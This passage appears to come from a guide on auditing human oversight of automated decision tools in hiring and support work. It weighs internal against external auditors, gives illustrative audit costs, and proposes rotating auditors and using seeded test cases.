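| Second review of 150 files | 10 |
| Preparing and running 60 seeded cases | 10 |
| Eight interviews | 6 |
| Analysis and findings | 14 |

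An outside firm charging $200 an hour would cost $11,200, plus the time it needs to learn how the organisation works. (These are illustrative figures.)

Internal auditors may report to the director who bought the tool. They should instead report to someone outside that director's department, such as the board's audit committee. Reviewers may also hesitate to tell an auditor from their own company that their manager forbids overrides.

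Outside auditors have their own conflict of interest, because the organisation chooses and pays them, and a firm that wants next year's contract has a reason to be lenient. They can also have worse access, since the organisation can give them a polished demonstration and withhold the raw logs. The contract should therefore let the auditor draw the sample, interview staff privately and report any refusal.

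TechDispatch recommends regular external audits of both the technology and the people who oversee it. It also describes a proposal by the researcher Johann Laux to rotate auditors or limit their terms so that they don't grow too close to the organisation. Laux also proposes that organisations publish the results of tests of their human oversight, which would make a lenient audit easier to spot.

Independence doesn't guarantee a good audit, though. DCWP was independent of the companies it reviewed but found far fewer problems than the Comptroller's staff did. A thorough internal audit is probably more useful than an outside one limited to reading policies.

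It seems best for a large employer or support operation to have an internal team run seeded cases and mystery contacts every few months, and an outside auditor repeat the whole procedure each year with a fresh sample. A firm that hires five people a year can't justify that, but it could still compare its rota with its number of applications, then check 30 rejections to see whether anyone opened the file first, which would take less than a day.
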